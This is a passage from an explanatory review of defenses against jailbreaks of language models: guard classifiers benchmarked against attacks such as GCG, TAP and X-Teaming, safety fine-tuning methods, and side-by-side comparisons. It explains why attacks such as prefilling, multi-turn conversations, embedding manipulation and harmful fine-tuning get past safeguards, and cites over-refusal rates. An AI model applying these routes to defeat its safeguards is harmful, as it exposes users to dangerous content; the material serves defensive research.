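The attacks cover all five families. One is a sample of 1,000 hand-written jailbreaks collected online. GCG and AutoDAN search for prompts automatically, TAP and LLM-Fuzzer have a language model rewrite them, and DrAttack breaks a request into less suspicious parts. MultiJail consists of 315 requests in Bengali. ActorAttack and X-Teaming spread the request over a conversation, and X-Teaming also adapts to the replies. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so partly harmful answers were excluded.

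In the table, the number before the slash is the attack success rate in percent, and the number after it is the pass rate, the share of attacks the guard lets through. All the guards shown check inputs, and "Llama Guard" refers to the original version.

| Attack | No guard | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 7.8 | 7.8 / 100 | 6.2 / 56 | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 3 | 0 / 1 |
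| GCG | 13 | 10 / 62 | 10 / 39 | 0 / 8 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| AutoDAN | 2 | 2 / 100 | 2 / 48 | 2 / 42 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| TAP | 13 | 14 / 100 | 14 / 46 | 17 / 94 | 3 / 6 | 3 / 7 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 49 | 48 / 100 | 45 / 68 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| DrAttack | 10 | 10 / 100 | 10 / 84 | 10 / 94 | 8 / 50 | 8 / 36 |
| MultiJail | 4.4 | 4.4 / 100 | 4.4 / 95 | 4.4 / 100 | 4.4 / 80 | 2.9 / 35 |
| ActorAttack | 22.7 | 22.7 / 100 | 22.0 / 97 | 22.5 / 100 | 15.0 / 76 | 14.3 / 74 |
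| X-Teaming | 91 | 96 / 100 | 91 / 100 | 91 / 100 | 96 / 98 | 92 / 96 |
| Average | 23.7 | 23.9 / 96 | 22.7 / 70 | 16.3 / 60 | 14.3 / 35 | 13.5 / 28 |

The perplexity filter gave no protection on average. Wang and colleagues set its threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in JailbreakBench, and it let through every prompt from eight of the nine attacks. It also let through 62% of the prompts from the ninth, GCG, which is the attack it was designed to stop. It worked far better on suffixes that GCG had optimized against Vicuna, letting through only 4% and cutting the success rate from 89% to 3%.

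The original Llama Guard barely helped either. The average attack success rate was 22.7% when it checked inputs and 22.5% when it checked outputs, compared with 23.7% without a guard. WildGuard and GuardReasoner did much better, but their averages understate the difference because they include X-Teaming, an attack that succeeded 91% of the time without a guard and alone adds ten points to the undefended average. Over the other eight attacks, the average success rate was 15.2% without a guard, 14.2% with Llama Guard, 4.1% with WildGuard and 3.7% with GuardReasoner.

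X-Teaming succeeded in more than 90% of cases against every guard except SmoothLLM (85%) and Gradient Cuff (64%). On Vicuna, its success rate with Gradient Cuff was 93%. Each message an input guard checks looks harmless on its own, but that probably doesn't fully explain these results. The output versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner had both sides of the conversation, and X-Teaming still succeeded against them in 95% or 96% of cases.

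SmoothLLM had the worst average attack success rate, 30.3%, which is higher than with no defense. Nearly all of the increase comes from ActorAttack, whose success rate rose from 23% to 89%. Against the other attacks, SmoothLLM made little difference overall and clearly helped only against GCG.

Some of the smaller differences are noise. TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming write new prompts each time they run, so their results vary even when a guard blocks nothing. On Vicuna, TAP succeeded 53% of the time without a guard and 83% with the perplexity filter. The filter could not have caused the rise, because it let through every TAP prompt. A 30-point change in one attack moves the nine-attack average by more than three points. GuardReasoner, WildGuard on inputs, Gradient Cuff and the better version of SelfDefend have averages between 13.5% and 15.0%, so the study does not establish which is best.

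### What the model would have refused anyway

Llama 3 refuses most of these attacks without a guard, so blocking them often does not lower the success rate. This is clearest with the Bengali requests, where WildGuard blocked 20% but the success rate stayed at 4.4%. It blocked half of the DrAttack prompts but lowered the success rate only from 10% to 8%. WildGuard mostly caught prompts that the model would have refused, and it missed most of those that worked.

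The overlap is smaller for LLM-Fuzzer, which varies hand-written templates. It succeeded against Llama 3 almost half the time, and Prompt Guard and WildGuard each blocked all of its prompts. Prompt Guard's results vary the most among the guards. It blocked all the hand-written jailbreaks and nearly all the GCG suffixes but let through 94% or more of the prompts from TAP, DrAttack and the multilingual and multi-turn attacks. This fits its training, which taught it to recognize the form of known attacks. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an earlier benchmark of guards, also found that some defenses fail on new attacks because their developers tuned them on a narrow range of jailbreaks.

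A guard's contribution is easier to see when the main model is weaker. Without a guard, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 64.9% of the attacks. Llama Guard on inputs reduced this to 50.6%, SelfDefend with its better instructions to 19.9%, and GuardReasoner on inputs to 15.6%. GuardReasoner stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had succeeded, which made a poorly trained model nearly as resistant as a well-trained one. GradSafe relies on the defended model's own reaction to harmful text, so it works worst on poorly trained models, which most need a guard. It let through 99.5% of the attacks on Vicuna, compared with 64% on Llama 3.

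The pass rates of input and output guards are not comparable. For every output guard in the study, the pass rate equals the success rate in each test, apparently because a harmless refusal that the guard lets through does not count as a pass. GuardReasoner's pass rate is 28.0% on inputs and 14.1% on outputs, but the difference mostly comes from the refusals, since its success rates are almost the same (13.5% and 14.1%).

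### False alarms, delay and memory

Wang and colleagues measured false positives on 805 ordinary instructions and on 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but look dangerous. They present most of the results as charts and as scores from 0 for the worst guard to 1 for the best. The highest false positive rate on OR-Bench was 22.1%, for one version of SelfDefend. The estimates in the table are converted from the scores, assuming that the lowest rate, for the perplexity filter, was close to zero. Other figures in the paper imply that the true rates are at most about three percentage points higher.

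| Guard | Attack success | OR-Bench prompts blocked (estimate) | Speed score | Memory score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Llama Guard, input | 22.7% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Llama Guard, output | 22.5% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| GradSafe | 22.4% | 3% | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 10% | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| SelfDefend, direct | 16.0% | 22% | 0.98 | 0.73 |
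| SelfDefend, intent | 15.0% | 9% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 2% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| WildGuard, input | 14.3% | 12% | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| WildGuard, output | 15.8% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| GuardReasoner, input | 13.5% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| GuardReasoner, output | 14.1% | 2% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Moving a guard from the input to the output made little difference to attack success but cut false alarms from about 12% to 2% for WildGuard and from about 10% to 2% for GuardReasoner. A question about killing a computer process may look suspicious on its own, but an answer full of technical commands makes its meaning clear. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of output guards, because when the main model wrongly refuses a harmless question, the guard passes the refusal and no false alarm is recorded, even though the user gets no answer. Unit 42, the research group of the security company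 Palo Alto Networks, also found few false alarms from output filters on commercial platforms and linked this to the training of the models behind them. The input filters it tested often misjudged requests to review code.

Checking outputs takes longer than checking inputs because the guard has to wait for the main model to finish. An input guard can save time on an attack by keeping the main model from running. Most guards added no more than about half a second on harmless prompts, but Gradient Cuff and GuardReasoner added more. GuardReasoner also used the most memory, though it may need less than it used. In its developers' tests, every size of GuardReasoner occupied about 78 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte card, which suggests that the software reserved nearly all the memory available.

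Wang and colleagues combine attack success, pass rate, delay, memory and false positives into one score with equal weights. Prompt Guard ranks first, and GuardReasoner applied to inputs ranks last despite having the lowest attack success rate. The perplexity filter ranks above both versions of GuardReasoner, although it let through 96% of the attacks. A developer who cares mainly about safety would weight the five measures very differently.

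A guard that is a language model also reads the attacker's text, so in principle an attacker could give it instructions. Wang and colleagues sent 203 prompt injections to five such set-ups. None of the guards abandoned its task, but they let through 51% to 91% of the injections. They had learned to detect harmful requests, and many injections contain nothing harmful apart from the attempt to take control.

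### Guards from 2026

Newer guards address some of these gaps, particularly in languages other than English. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, argue that existing detectors learn the surface patterns of attacks in particular languages. They translated English prompts into other languages and back, and kept only the translations that kept their meaning and still worked as jailbreaks or ordinary requests. This gave them 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 harmless prompts in 11 languages. They then trained a small detector, MLJailDe, to place jailbreaks with the same intent close together in its internal representation, whatever the language, and far from harmless prompts.

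MLJailDe reached an F1 score of 98.5%, and 97.1% on languages absent from its training data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of jailbreaks that the guard catches. If both were 98.5% on a test set with the same mix as the full collection, the guard would miss 1.5% of jailbreaks and block about 0.8% of harmless prompts. That is a strong result, but it depends on a collection in which more than a third of the prompts are jailbreaks. If only one request in 1,000 were a jailbreak, roughly nine out of ten alarms would be false at the same error rates. F1 also doesn't measure how the main model responds to the jailbreaks that the guard misses. *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes another new detector, reports attack success, pass rate and false positives separately, as Wang and colleagues did. It also reports delay and memory use.

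Guards also behave differently when they check text other than chat messages. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested them on agents that carry out physical tasks. Llama Guard blocked 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked the instruction and the agent's view of its surroundings. It blocked 18.4% when it checked the agent's detailed plan, plausibly because a list of concrete actions contains verbs that seem risky out of context. EMBGuard, a guard for such agents, blocked 18.1% of safe tasks at the first check and 26.8% at the second. Adding the camera image lowered its false alarms on plans to 18.1%, but it also let more attacks through because the image diluted the signs of danger in the text.

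False alarms reduced the number of safe tasks the agent completed. It completed 61.9% of them without a guard, 59.2% with Llama Guard at the earlier point, and 45.2% with EMBGuard checking plans from text alone. Checking later in the process increased false alarms for these agents, because a plan by itself contains less context than the instruction it came from. Later checks had the opposite effect for a chat assistant, where the answer makes the meaning of the request clearer.

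## How does safety fine-tuning work?

Safety fine-tuning puts the defense into the model's weights, so it needs no extra text in the prompt and no second model at run time. Xu and colleagues count it among the most common defenses partly for this reason. But developers must repeat the training for every model, which takes computing power, expertise and good data. A model's training seems to affect its resistance to jailbreaks more than its size does. When Mazeika and colleagues attacked six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, size made no consistent difference within a family, but some families were much harder to jailbreak than others.

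### Refusals from examples and preferences

The simplest method shows the model harmful requests together with good refusals. For a request *x* and a refusal *y*, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to minimize

L_SFT = −Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁).

This makes each token of the refusal more probable, given the request and the tokens before it.

*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes how Meta fine-tuned its model for safety. Annotators wrote prompts that combined a type of risk, such as crime or bad medical advice, with a style of attack, such as role play or misspelling, and then wrote a safe answer to each. After a few thousand examples, the model often wrote more detailed safe answers than the average annotator, so Meta switched to preference training, in which people compare answers instead of writing them. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement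 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. An annotator writes a prompt meant to draw out unsafe behavior and picks the safest of several answers from the model.
2. A second model, the reward model *r*, learns to predict these choices. If *y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *y*⁻ a rejected one, the usual loss is −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), which is small when the preferred answer gets the higher score.
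3. The language model answers more such prompts, and training shifts it toward answers with high scores. The usual objective is to maximize the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) minus β × D_KL, where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty keeps the model from drifting too far in pursuit of a high score.

An early version of Llama 2 wrote a scam email on request, and the version after safety RLHF refused. Meta also varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples while keeping the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples. Safety scores rose sharply and helpfulness scores stayed level, although both came from Meta's own reward models. Human testers give more independent evidence. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, the successful attacks each tester found per hour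 on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

### Moving a safety prompt into the weights

Meta also trained Llama 2 with context distillation, which teaches a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the technique because a long prompt takes up room in the model's input and costs computation on every request. If *p*₀ is the original model, *C* the prompt and *X* ordinary text, the new model *p*_θ minimizes

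L(θ) = D_KL(*p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*_θ(*X*)).

Context distillation trains a model to act as if it had the prompt in its input, which differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its input predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns to predict lists of this kind, but it does not start its next text with 64.

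Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt of 14 conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. In their larger models, distillation reduced toxic text about as much as the prompt did. People who compared the two versions slightly preferred the one with the prompt, choosing it about 53% of the time.

For Llama 2, Meta added a short safety instruction before adversarial prompts, collected the model's answers, and then trained the model on the same prompts and answers with the instruction removed. The model trained this way sometimes gave vague answers full of generic warnings. Meta therefore kept an answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the model's original answer without the instruction. It also left out ordinary prompts because including them led to more false refusals.

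Context distillation uses fine-tuning to put the content of a prompt into a model's weights. An instruction to be responsible starts as a sentence that a developer can read and edit, and it ends up as small changes to billions of numbers. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that, in theory, the distilled model can do no better than the prompted one. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that, even after distillation, a safety prompt made the finished Llama 2 safer in experiments, and that Meta later removed the default prompt from its official code to make the model more helpful.

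### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Models trained in these ways tend to refuse in stock phrases. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that much of the model's safety depended on these openings. The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

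The probability of a harmful answer *h* is a product, which explains why a change to the opening can be enough:

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(*h*₂, *h*₃, … | *x*, *h*₁).

Suppose safety training lowers the probability that a harmful answer starts with *h*₁ to 0.001, but leaves the probability that the model then finishes it at 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of only 0.0009, so the model looks safe. But if anything makes the answer start with *h*₁, the model will probably finish it. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that models with and without safety training gave to each token of harmful answers, and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens.

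"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" argues that safety fine-tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, and attributes this to how models are trained. People who write example refusals don't write half of a harmful answer and then stop, so the model sees no examples of stopping partway. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuation, so the reward model never penalizes that continuation.

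Some interfaces let a user prefill, or write the start of, the model's answer. With five harmful tokens prefilled, Llama 2 gave a harmful answer 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57% of the time. Shallow refusal also helps explain why GCG works, since GCG looks for suffixes that make the model start its answer by agreeing.

The repair that Qi and colleagues proposed was to train on exactly the unnatural examples that people don't write. Each one contains a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and then a refusal *r*. The loss is

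L = −α × log P(*r* | *x*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ) − (1 − α) × log P(*y*′ | *x*′),

averaged over the examples, where *x*′ and *y*′ are harmless requests with the model's original answers. In half of the cases *k* was zero, and in the rest it was a random number up to 100. With only 256 harmful examples, the success rate after a five-token prefill fell from 42% to 3%, and after 40 tokens from 57% to under 5%. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 66% to 19%, so the repair also helped against an attack that doesn't touch the answer directly.

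Longer prefills defeat this repair more often. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that models with the repair refused only about 40% of the time after a prefill of 500 harmful tokens. Safety training was shallow in newer models too, and Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. These figures may be somewhat too low, because the test detected refusals by string matching over only the next 50 tokens.

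The same study found that the models' hidden states still clearly signaled harm. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted the marker that opens an assistant turn into the middle of a harmful answer, a simple classifier could detect the harm from the hidden state at that point more than 99.5% of the time. Used as a check while the model writes, the classifier stopped nearly all harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models can often recognize harm without refusing. However, the method adds a check at run time rather than improving the training.

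Two 2026 papers try to move the safety decision away from the opening phrase of the response. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* trains models to take on a safe role instead of copying refusals. On most of the models tested, prefilling raised the attack success rate much less than it did after ordinary supervised training, and the models refused fewer harmless questions. *ShallowDefend* keeps the decision early but trains the model to first write an explicit assessment of the request, ending with a decision that controls the answer.

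Studies of models' internals also provide evidence that safety is shallow. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites Huang and colleagues, who traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens), and Kazemi and colleagues, who bypassed a model's safeguards through a single neuron. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such results come from particular models and attacks, and don't show that safety as a whole is only a filter attached to an otherwise unchanged model.

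### Attacks inside the training loop

A second weakness is that the training data contain only some kinds of attack. Adversarial training addresses this by generating new attacks against the model while it learns. HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) introduced a version called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which generates the attacks with GCG. Because GCG takes about 20 minutes to find one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them a little at a time.

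1. Draw eight attacks from the pool and improve each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
2. Compute an "away" loss, −log(1 − P(*t* | *x*)), where *t* is the agreeable answer that attack *x* aims for. This loss falls as that answer becomes less likely.
3. Compute a "toward" loss, −log P(refusal | *x*), which falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely.
4. Add the ordinary supervised loss on harmless conversations, so that the model stays useful, and update the weights to reduce the sum.
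5. Repeat 500 times, and replace 20% of the pool with fresh attacks after every 50 updates.

The training took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Running GCG from scratch for every attack in every update would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

R2D2 cut GCG's success rate to 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, but it helped less against attacks that don't resemble GCG. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) later tested the R2D2 model and found that GCG succeeded 8% of the time, prefilling 47%, PAIR 60% and TAP 69%. Mazeika and colleagues suggested adding several kinds of attack to the training loop.

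Latent adversarial training avoids having to choose among them. Instead of searching for hostile text, it disturbs the model's hidden states directly, on the theory that many different attacks produce similar changes there. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a lower part *f*, which turns a request into hidden states, and an upper part *g*, which turns hidden states into an answer. The simulated attacker looks for a small disturbance δ that makes a harmful answer likely:

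δ\* = argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log P(harmful answer | *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ)).

The defender then adjusts the weights to minimize −log P(refusal | *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ\*)). The limit ε keeps the disturbance small. Hidden states are lists of numbers, not words, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly, which is much faster than testing one token after another. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers and the token embeddings at once. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama 3 8B.

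| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With latent and embedding attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| GCG with many harmful examples | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Extra refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, while the full method made it less vulnerable to all four attacks. On Llama 2, the full method took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, and R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much. When Sheshadri and colleagues attacked the Llama 3 model by hand, they still found prompts that jailbroke it.

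### Breaking the internal path to a harmful answer

Circuit Breakers, a method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the model's internal representation of a harmful answer unusable, so that the model breaks off into a refusal or nonsense. They reasoned that a model must form some such representation to write a harmful answer, whichever attack prompted it, so the method doesn't train the model on attacks.

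The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers. If the model already refuses well, this set omits the requests for those answers, because they would trigger a refusal before any harmful representation formed. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and refusals that the model should keep. It also includes XSTest's questions, so XSTest is a poor test of over-refusal in these models.

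Let rep₀(*x*) be the hidden states of the original model, which stays frozen, and rep(*x*) those of the model in training. For a harmful text *x*ₛ and a retained text *x*ᵣ, the two losses are

L_reroute = max(0, cos(rep₀(*x*ₛ), rep(*x*ₛ)))

L_retain = ‖rep₀(*x*ᵣ) − rep(*x*ᵣ)‖.

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The two models are identical at the start, so the rerouting loss is 1. Training turns the representation of harmful text until it is at right angles to the original and the loss is 0. The retain loss is the distance between the old and new representations of harmless text, so it penalizes any change to them.

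At step *t* of *T*, the total loss is

L = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) × L_reroute + α(*t*/2*T*) × L_retain,

so rerouting dominates at first, and by the end the two terms count equally. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights. Circuit Breakers did far better than R2D2 on most attacks in its original tests, but Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon reached a 100% success rate by manipulating the input embeddings.

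### Training a model to reason about a policy

The methods so far teach safety through examples, scores or internal changes, without giving the model the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules themselves. The method requires a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers.

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
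2. For each training request, put the relevant part of the written safety policy into the system prompt, and have the model reason about the policy and answer.
3. Use a reward model that knows the policy to filter out poor results.
4. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, the reasoning and the answers.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, again with a reward model that knows the policy.

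Steps 2 to 4 amount to context distillation with the reasoning included. The supervised loss is the same as for refusals, except that *y* now contains a chain of thought that refers to the policy. The model learns to recall and apply the rules rather than inferring them from thousands of labeled answers. In OpenAI's example, o1 decodes a request written in a cipher, recognizes that the cipher is a trick, checks the request against the policy and refuses. o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other 2024 models, and it refused fewer harmless questions than they did.

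Outside researchers have built similar data from published rules. *STAR-1* (2025) sorted requests into eight categories and wrote a policy for each, based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. For instance, a request for an email designed to steal banking details falls under privacy and personal data. A strong reasoning model then wrote the reasoning and answers.

Training a weaker model on a stronger model's reasoning does not fully replace the weaker model's original behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the reasoning of several larger ones. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. When a student gave an unsafe answer, it often answered the same request safely in most of eight attempts. The student's token probabilities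 stayed closest to those of the model before this training in the unsafe answers.

Based on this finding, the researchers tried generating eight answers to each request and keeping the one whose internal representation differed most from the original model's. Attack success fell by 28% to 35% on average across three test sets, but scores on mathematics and general knowledge also fell, by about 8% and 11%, and generating eight answers took more computation. The student models learned from other models, whereas OpenAI's method can train a model on its own reasoning, so the results may not apply to OpenAI's models.

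### How later fine-tuning removes safety

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, and this can undo its safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22% after two weight updates and to 88% after six. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training. After training on conversation summaries, the model gave harmful answers 23% of the time. Fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of the model's answers most, as safety training had.

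The proposed repair is a loss that resists changes to those tokens:

L = −Σ (2/βᵢ) × log σ(βᵢ × log[P_new(*y*ᵢ) / P_old(*y*ᵢ)]),

where both probabilities depend on the request and the preceding tokens. When βᵢ is small, this is nearly the ordinary supervised loss. When βᵢ is large, training on a token loses force as soon as the new model gives it a higher probability than the old one did. Suppose that probability has grown by a factor of 2.7. With β = 2, the value Qi and colleagues used for the second to fifth tokens, the pull toward a further increase is down to 24% of its normal strength. With β = 0.1, the value for later tokens, it is still at 95%.

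After training on the 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6% with this loss and 89% with the ordinary one. After training on the summaries, the rate was 3% with this loss, and the model summarized almost as well as it did with the ordinary one. This loss suits a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and chooses which loss is used. It can't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can use the ordinary loss.

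*Representation Noising* (2024) tries to build this resistance into the weights before release, but it does little against jailbreaks. GCG's success rate fell only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that as few as ten harmful examples can undo safety training. It proposes to start teaching safety during pretraining, when the model first learns from large amounts of text, but still calls truly deep alignment an open challenge.

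### What developers reported in 2026

Recent models refuse jailbreaks much more reliably than earlier ones, at least in some areas. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited new training techniques. GPT-6 Astra's responses to the other 8.5% were not necessarily harmful. OpenAI combines the trained refusals with classifiers.

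Safety has not improved steadily on every topic. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely fixed this by changing the system prompt of its chat service, and was working to address the problem when training future models. In its next card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that safety instructions in the system prompt again improved the model's behavior.

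## Which defense stops the most attacks in side-by-side tests?

Most of the studies described so far tested one kind of defense, each with its own models, attacks and judge, so ranking their results makes little sense. Few researchers have run a safety prompt, a guard classifier and a safety fine-tuning method against the same attacks on the same models. Xu and colleagues did so in 2026, and the most effective defense depended on the model. The safety prompt stopped the most attacks of the three on Llama 3 8B but by far the fewest on Mistral 7B.

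### All three defenses on two models

Xu and colleagues tested each defense on its own, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 13 attacks, including an optimized search, rewriting by other models, ciphers, foreign languages and conversations of up to 20 turns. They chose Self-Reminder as the safety prompt, Llama Guard as the guard classifier and Circuit Breakers as the fine-tuning method. They also tested Hidden State Guard, a classifier that reads the model's internal states instead of the text, and Aligner, a second model that rewrites the finished answer.

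GPT-4o scored the answers, Llama Guard served as a second judge, and people settled the disagreements. Llama Guard was also one of the defenses being tested, so it may miss the same harm in both roles. The human check should limit this problem.

For each attack, the study reports the share of previously successful attempts that a defense stopped. The table shows the unweighted average of these shares across the 13 attacks. It also shows the remaining attack success rate, calculated from the study's success rates without a defense. The remaining rates are approximate because the baselines in the study's tables don't match exactly.

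| Defense | Mistral 7B: successes stopped | Mistral 7B: attack success left | Llama 3 8B: successes stopped | Llama 3 8B: attack success left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | – | 42% |
| Self-Reminder | 31% | 40% | 91% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 21% | 58% | 17% |
| Circuit Breakers | 71% | 17% | 77% | 12% |
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 7% | 92% | 5% |
| Aligner | 45% | 32% | 39% | 23% |

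Mistral with Self-Reminder still gave a harmful answer to about 40% of the attacks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak safety training. They list a system prompt as Mistral's only alignment method, while Llama 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

Meta had already trained Llama 3 for safety, so the 91% measures what a prompt adds to that training, and the 77% measures what another round of fine-tuning adds. These results don't show that a prompt works better than safety training as a whole.

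### Where the order reverses

Results vary widely by attack, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the percentage of otherwise successful attacks that each defense stopped. PAIR is the rewriting attack described earlier, and PAP rephrases the request using persuasion techniques. ActorBreaker works over the course of a conversation, and CodeAttacker presents the request as a programming task.

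| Attack | Mistral: Self-Reminder | Mistral: Llama Guard | Mistral: Circuit Breakers | Llama 3: Self-Reminder | Llama 3: Llama Guard | Llama 3: Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 15 | 25 | 47 | 78 | 0 | 76 |
| PAP | 1 | 33 | 68 | 94 | 36 | 96 |
| ActorBreaker | 15 | 21 | 63 | 62 | 52 | 24 |
| CodeAttacker | 61 | 96 | 80 | 93 | 93 | 29 |

Against ActorBreaker, Circuit Breakers did best on Mistral and worst on Llama 3, while Self-Reminder did the opposite. Across all 13 attacks, Self-Reminder was never the best of the three defenses on Mistral, but on Llama 3 it was best or tied for best against nine. Llama Guard's performance varied widely between attacks. On Mistral, it stopped more than 85% of otherwise successful attempts for seven attacks and between 21% and 59% for the other six.

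The differences in Llama Guard's results between models are harder to explain than the safety prompt's, because Llama Guard classifies the same kind of text whichever model it protects. One possible reason is that PAIR writes new prompts for each target. The prompts that get past Llama 3 may be subtler than those that work on Mistral, and so harder for a guard to catch. The results for AutoDAN-Turbo, which also learns from the target's replies, fit this explanation, since Llama Guard stopped 31% of its successful attacks on Mistral and none on Llama 3. The results for ActorBreaker don't fit, because Llama Guard did better against it on Llama 3 than on Mistral.

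Some of the percentages are based on very few successful attacks. An attack that makes random changes to the text succeeded against undefended Llama 3 in only 22 of 200 attempts. Self-Reminder stopped all 22 and Circuit Breakers stopped 20, so the gap between 100% and 91% comes from two attacks.

Hidden State Guard had the best averages in the study. It prevented at least 96% of successes on both models for 11 of the 13 attacks. It did much worse against ActorBreaker (32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama 3) and against requests in other languages (20% and 49%). Xu and colleagues conclude that input filters work best, naming both Hidden State Guard and Llama Guard. Their results support this only for Hidden State Guard, since Llama Guard did worse than Circuit Breakers on both models and worse than the prompt on Llama 3.

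The study also doesn't show how many harmless requests these filters would block. Xu and colleagues checked for side effects using questions about logic, arithmetic, calculus and American football, which look nothing like harmful requests. A filter that blocked every question containing a suspicious word could pass this test.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on HarmBench to test whether newer models resist its attacks merely because they saw the benchmark in training. Their results also provide a second, rougher measure of fine-tuning as a defense. The average attack success rate fell from 60% to 32% on HarmBench's own requests and by about 26 percentage points on new ones, which would be less protection than Circuit Breakers gave Mistral. However, the published table has the same 13 numbers for Mistral on HarmBench and for Qwen on the new requests, almost certainly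 because of a copying error, which affects both averages.

### What the five defenses add to each request

Xu and colleagues also measured the extra tokens, memory and time that each defense needs.

| Defense | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 0 | 0 MB | 0.21 s |
| Self-Reminder | 87 | 0 MB | 1.36 s |
| Llama Guard | 636 | 15,317 MB | 0.82 s |
| Hidden State Guard | 298 | 5,904 MB | 3.23 s |
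| Aligner | 2,279 | 5,904 MB | 29.68 s |

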